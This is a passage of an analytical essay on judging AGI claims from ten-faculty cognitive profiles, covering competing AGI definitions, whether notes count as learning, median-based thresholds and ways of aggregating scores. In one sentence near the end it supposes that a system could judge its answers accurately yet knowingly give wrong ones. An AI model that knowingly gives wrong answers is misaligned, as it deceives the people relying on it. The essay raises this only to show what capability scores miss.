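Burnell and colleagues come close to making this argument. When discussing how to validate the taxonomy, they write that lagging behind humans in one or more faculties "would clearly demonstrate" that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that a system below the human median on some faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real-world contexts. This is true of most people, so it could also be true of an AGI.

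### Whether AGI requires human breadth

The sceptic starts from one definition of AGI, but OpenAI, Brockman's company, uses another. Its charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Since the definition requires only "most" such work, a system could outperform people at 60% of it and be hopeless at the rest, perhaps because the rest requires understanding other people. A low social cognition score would therefore be compatible with AGI under this definition.

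*A Definition of AGI* rejects economic definitions because a narrow technology can be very valuable, as the iPhone is, without being generally intelligent. It also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. The iPhone is a good objection to a profit threshold. It is a weaker objection to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, because no phone does that.

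According to Burnell and colleagues, DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI*, treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, and proposes a series of stages toward systems that are both highly capable and highly general. It therefore doesn't treat AGI as a single yes-or-no question. A system with nine excellent faculties and one poor one would be highly capable but less general than a person. Whether it counted as AGI would depend on the threshold set for each dimension.

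The argument therefore works best against someone who accepts the DeepMind Institute's definition, which requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A low score cannot refute Huang's statement as it stands, because Huang did not define AGI.

### Whether an AGI needs every faculty

Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably not relevant to artificial systems. If a system does not need an ability, doing badly at it is not evidence against the system's general intelligence.

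Some abilities in the taxonomy may not be necessary for general intelligence. One part of memory is forgetting, the removal of outdated or irrelevant information, which Burnell and colleagues consider important for efficient storage and retrieval. A system with abundant storage and a good search method might need to forget much less than a person does. They describe attention as critical for a system with limited cognitive resources, so a system that can process everything in front of it could need much less of it. They also say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Deaf people do not lack general intelligence, for example, but a system that cannot hear would lose points for perception.

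These examples concern parts of faculties. It is much harder to imagine a generally intelligent system that cannot learn, reason or notice its own mistakes. The sceptic's case is therefore stronger if the low score comes from a weakness in an ability that a person would also need to be generally intelligent. A single score for memory or perception does not show whether that is the case.

*A Definition of AGI* also has ten categories, but they differ from DeepMind's. Speed and mathematics each have their own category, while metacognition, attention and social cognition do not. Some social abilities fall under other categories, such as theory of mind under reasoning. Speed counts for a tenth of the total, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat it as separate from the faculties. A slow system with excellent scores on all ten DeepMind faculties would therefore fall short of AGI under *A Definition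 of AGI*.

A sceptic can use a profile to refute a claim of AGI even if DeepMind's list of faculties is incomplete, because it is enough that the system lacks one faculty an AGI must have. Anyone using the profile to establish AGI would also have to show that the list leaves out nothing essential.

### Whether notes count as learning

Even an essential faculty can be hard to test fairly, and learning is the most contested example. Many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given. Burnell and colleagues say that for robust and adaptive behaviour, a system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. Forrester's analysts were impressed that GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games, but pointed out that it does not retain what it learned after the run ends.

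Developers can work around this limitation by having the system write notes and read them later. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said this approach had gone "unreasonably far" and that whether memories are stored in the network or on a scratchpad was a detail. On this view, the question is whether the system behaves as if it can learn from its users and adapt to their needs.

*A Definition of AGI* is more critical of such workarounds, which it calls "capability contortions". It argues that long inputs are an inefficient substitute for long-term memory and will not scale to tasks that need context built up over days or weeks. Similarly, a search tool can hide a system's failure to recall facts it has learned. These workarounds may create a brittle illusion of general ability.

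The DeepMind taxonomy is consistent with Brockman's view in principle, because it covers what a system can do, not how it does it. In practice, the outcome could depend on the length of the test. A system with good notes might match people on a one-hour learning test but fall far behind over a month, as the notes become too long, too vague or out of date. In that case, only the one-month result could refute a claim of AGI.

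### Most people are below the median at something

The sceptic also has to define "the human level". Suppose it means beating the human median on all ten faculties, as the system in the hypothetical profile does. Half of people beat the median on any one faculty, so if people's scores on the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would reach that level.

Human abilities are positively correlated, which makes passing easier. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 passes. When a general factor accounts for half of the variance in ten tests, the average correlation is slightly lower, at 0.44.

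The figure of one in 11 has a short proof. Each person gets eleven independent numbers from the same bell curve, one for each of the ten faculties and one extra. The person's score on a faculty is that faculty's number minus the extra number. Any two scores share the extra number, which contributes half of the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median on all ten faculties exactly when the extra number is the smallest of the eleven, which has a probability of 1/11.

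Lower thresholds exclude fewer people, but still a surprising number.

| Level required on every faculty | People who reach it if faculties are unrelated | People who reach it if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.1% | 9% |
| 25th percentile | 6% | 31% |
| 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |
| 1st percentile | 90% | 93% |

If scores on different faculties have a correlation of 0.5, half of all people are below the 14th percentile on at least one faculty. If being at the 40th percentile for attention meant that a system was not generally intelligent, most adults would not be generally intelligent by the same standard.

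Burnell and colleagues can reasonably reply that they compare a system with people one faculty at a time and do not require any individual to pass all ten comparisons. They also make only a modest prediction from a score below the median. This defends most of what they say about profiles, but not their claim about what a lagging faculty would "clearly demonstrate". If lagging means scoring below the median, that claim absurdly implies that ten out of eleven people fail to match the generality of human intelligence.

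Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as able to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately. But by the same arithmetic, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform only one person in 11 on all ten. Another one in 11 would outperform it on all ten, and everyone else would do better than it on some faculties and worse on others.

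There is still a case for holding an AI system to a higher standard than a person. People have different weaknesses, so a team can give each job to someone who is good at it, but copies of one system all have the same weaknesses. If the system is poor at noticing its own errors, adding more copies will not help much, and a company that had replaced its whole staff with them would have nobody to catch the mistakes. On this argument, the right comparison is with a group of people, and it is not unreasonable to require the median on every faculty.

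Whatever the threshold, a score slightly below it is weak evidence that a system falls short. Suppose a system is truly at the 55th percentile on all ten faculties, and researchers estimate each percentile from a sample of 100 people, with a standard error of five points. Each estimate has a 16% chance of falling below 50. If the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten estimates will fall below 50. To keep the risk of a false alarm near 5% for a system at the median, the sceptic should look for a score about 2.6 standard errors below the median, which is the 37th percentile with a sample of 100 people or the 46th with 1,000.

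### How to turn ten scores into a verdict

*A Definition of AGI* gets from a profile to a verdict by adding up the scores, rather than by requiring a minimum on every faculty. Each of its ten categories is worth 10%, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. The total is equivalent to the arithmetic mean of the category scores, so a strength in one category can make up for a weakness in another.

In a geometric mean, high scores make up for low ones less than they do in an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. System A from earlier sections, which scores 70 on every faculty, has a geometric mean of 70. System B, which scores 85 on eight faculties and 10 on both metacognition and social cognition, has a geometric mean of (85⁸ × 10²)^(1/10), or about 55. The minimum, which doesn't let high scores make up for low ones, is 70 for A and 10 for B.

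All three belong to one family of averages:

average = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero and the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. At p = −1, B's average is about 34. Choosing p therefore means deciding how much a strength may make up for a weakness.

The table applies these rules to A and B and to the category scores that *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 and GPT-5, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows how many scores are at least 70.

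| Rule | System A | System B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 | 27 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | about 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores of at least 70 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. That zero makes both the geometric mean and the minimum of its scores zero.

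*A Definition of AGI* calls its total score a convenience that could mislead, and recommends publishing the profile too. It compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power, which suggests a summary score closer to the minimum of the component scores. It also says that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would be functionally impaired by a form of amnesia.

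But the stricter rules have problems too. The geometric mean and the minimum are both zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so neither shows any of the progress between the two models. The geometric mean can also jump after a change that users would hardly notice. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1 out of 100, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 39.

The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose system A's true score is 70 on every faculty, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of three points. The lowest of the ten measured scores will be about 65 on average. Dividing the faculties into more categories would lower it further, because each added score is another chance to get a low score by chance alone.

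Another rule, from Marcus and Brundage, requires a system to succeed at eight of ten tasks. Applied to faculties instead, with a passing score of 70, it would accept system B despite its two severe weaknesses. But a difficult task may require several faculties at once, so a system with poor metacognition could fail many of the ten tasks. The rule may therefore be stricter for tasks than for faculties.

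For judging a claim of AGI, requiring a minimum score on each faculty seems the best of these rules, provided the minimum is well below the median and the scores are precise enough to show whether a system meets it. This rule fits the idea that general intelligence has no large gaps. An arithmetic mean is more useful for tracking progress toward AGI, because it rises with improvement in any faculty.

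The 100% mark has the same problem as the standard of reaching the median on every faculty. According to *A Definition of AGI*, it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, not just someone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score below 100%. The total is not a percentile, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it outperforms 57% of people.

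The *A Definition of AGI* project page gives total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those scores are too old to settle a dispute about GPT-6 Astra, which has since been shown to learn unfamiliar games and keep useful notes as it plays.

### Why a profile refutes more easily than it confirms

A single low score can refute a claim of AGI if the faculty is essential, the test is sound and the score is clearly below the threshold. To confirm the claim, all ten tests must be sound, the list of faculties must be complete and the threshold must be high enough.

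Suppose each test has an independent 90% chance of measuring the faculty it is named after. If a developer relies on ten high scores, the chance that all ten tests are sound is only 35% (0.9¹⁰), compared with 90% for a sceptic who relies on one low score. The true chances are unknown, but the developer's case is weaker than the sceptic's at any figure below 100%.

A high score may also overstate a system's ability, because the system may have seen similar questions in training or may be using a search tool in place of memory. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, criticizes claims of AGI mainly for confusing high benchmark performance with real-world flexibility.

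Low scores can also mislead. A confusing format or a poor harness can make a capable system fail, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 show. A refutation of an AGI claim also applies only to the system that researchers tested. If a developer later gives that system a better memory, researchers have to test the new version before repeating the conclusion.

Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before concluding that a system had reached AGI, even if it scored at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Such a system would match almost anyone in the sample across the whole taxonomy, they say, but no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities. A sample of 1,000 adults, for example, may not include a single professional mathematician, simultaneous interpreter or hostage negotiator.

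Such a profile would also leave out the system's propensities, which could matter more than all ten scores. For example, a system could outperform nearly everyone at judging whether its answers are right and still knowingly give wrong ones.

### Whether beating people at everything is superintelligence

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 450* that a system that fully outperformed humans across the taxonomy might be a superintelligence, so he reads the framework as a test for something beyond AGI. He also warns from experience that once an AI system masters a test, people usually discover all the ways the test was broken.

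Some arithmetic supports Clark's reading. If scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 100,000 is at or above the 99th percentile on all ten. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curves at their far ends, but such all-round ability would clearly be so rare that no one in a typical sample would have it.

A profile can be rare among people without being superhuman. *A Definition of AGI* reserves the word superintelligence for an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A system at the 99th percentile for reasoning would still be behind 1% of people, or ten million in a population of one billion. About 7% of people would beat it on at least one of the ten faculties, including many of the specialists whom companies and governments consult on their hardest problems.

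Beating everyone in the sample on every faculty would be stronger evidence. But this definition of superintelligence requires a system to greatly exceed people, and percentiles cannot show that because they stop at the top of the human range.
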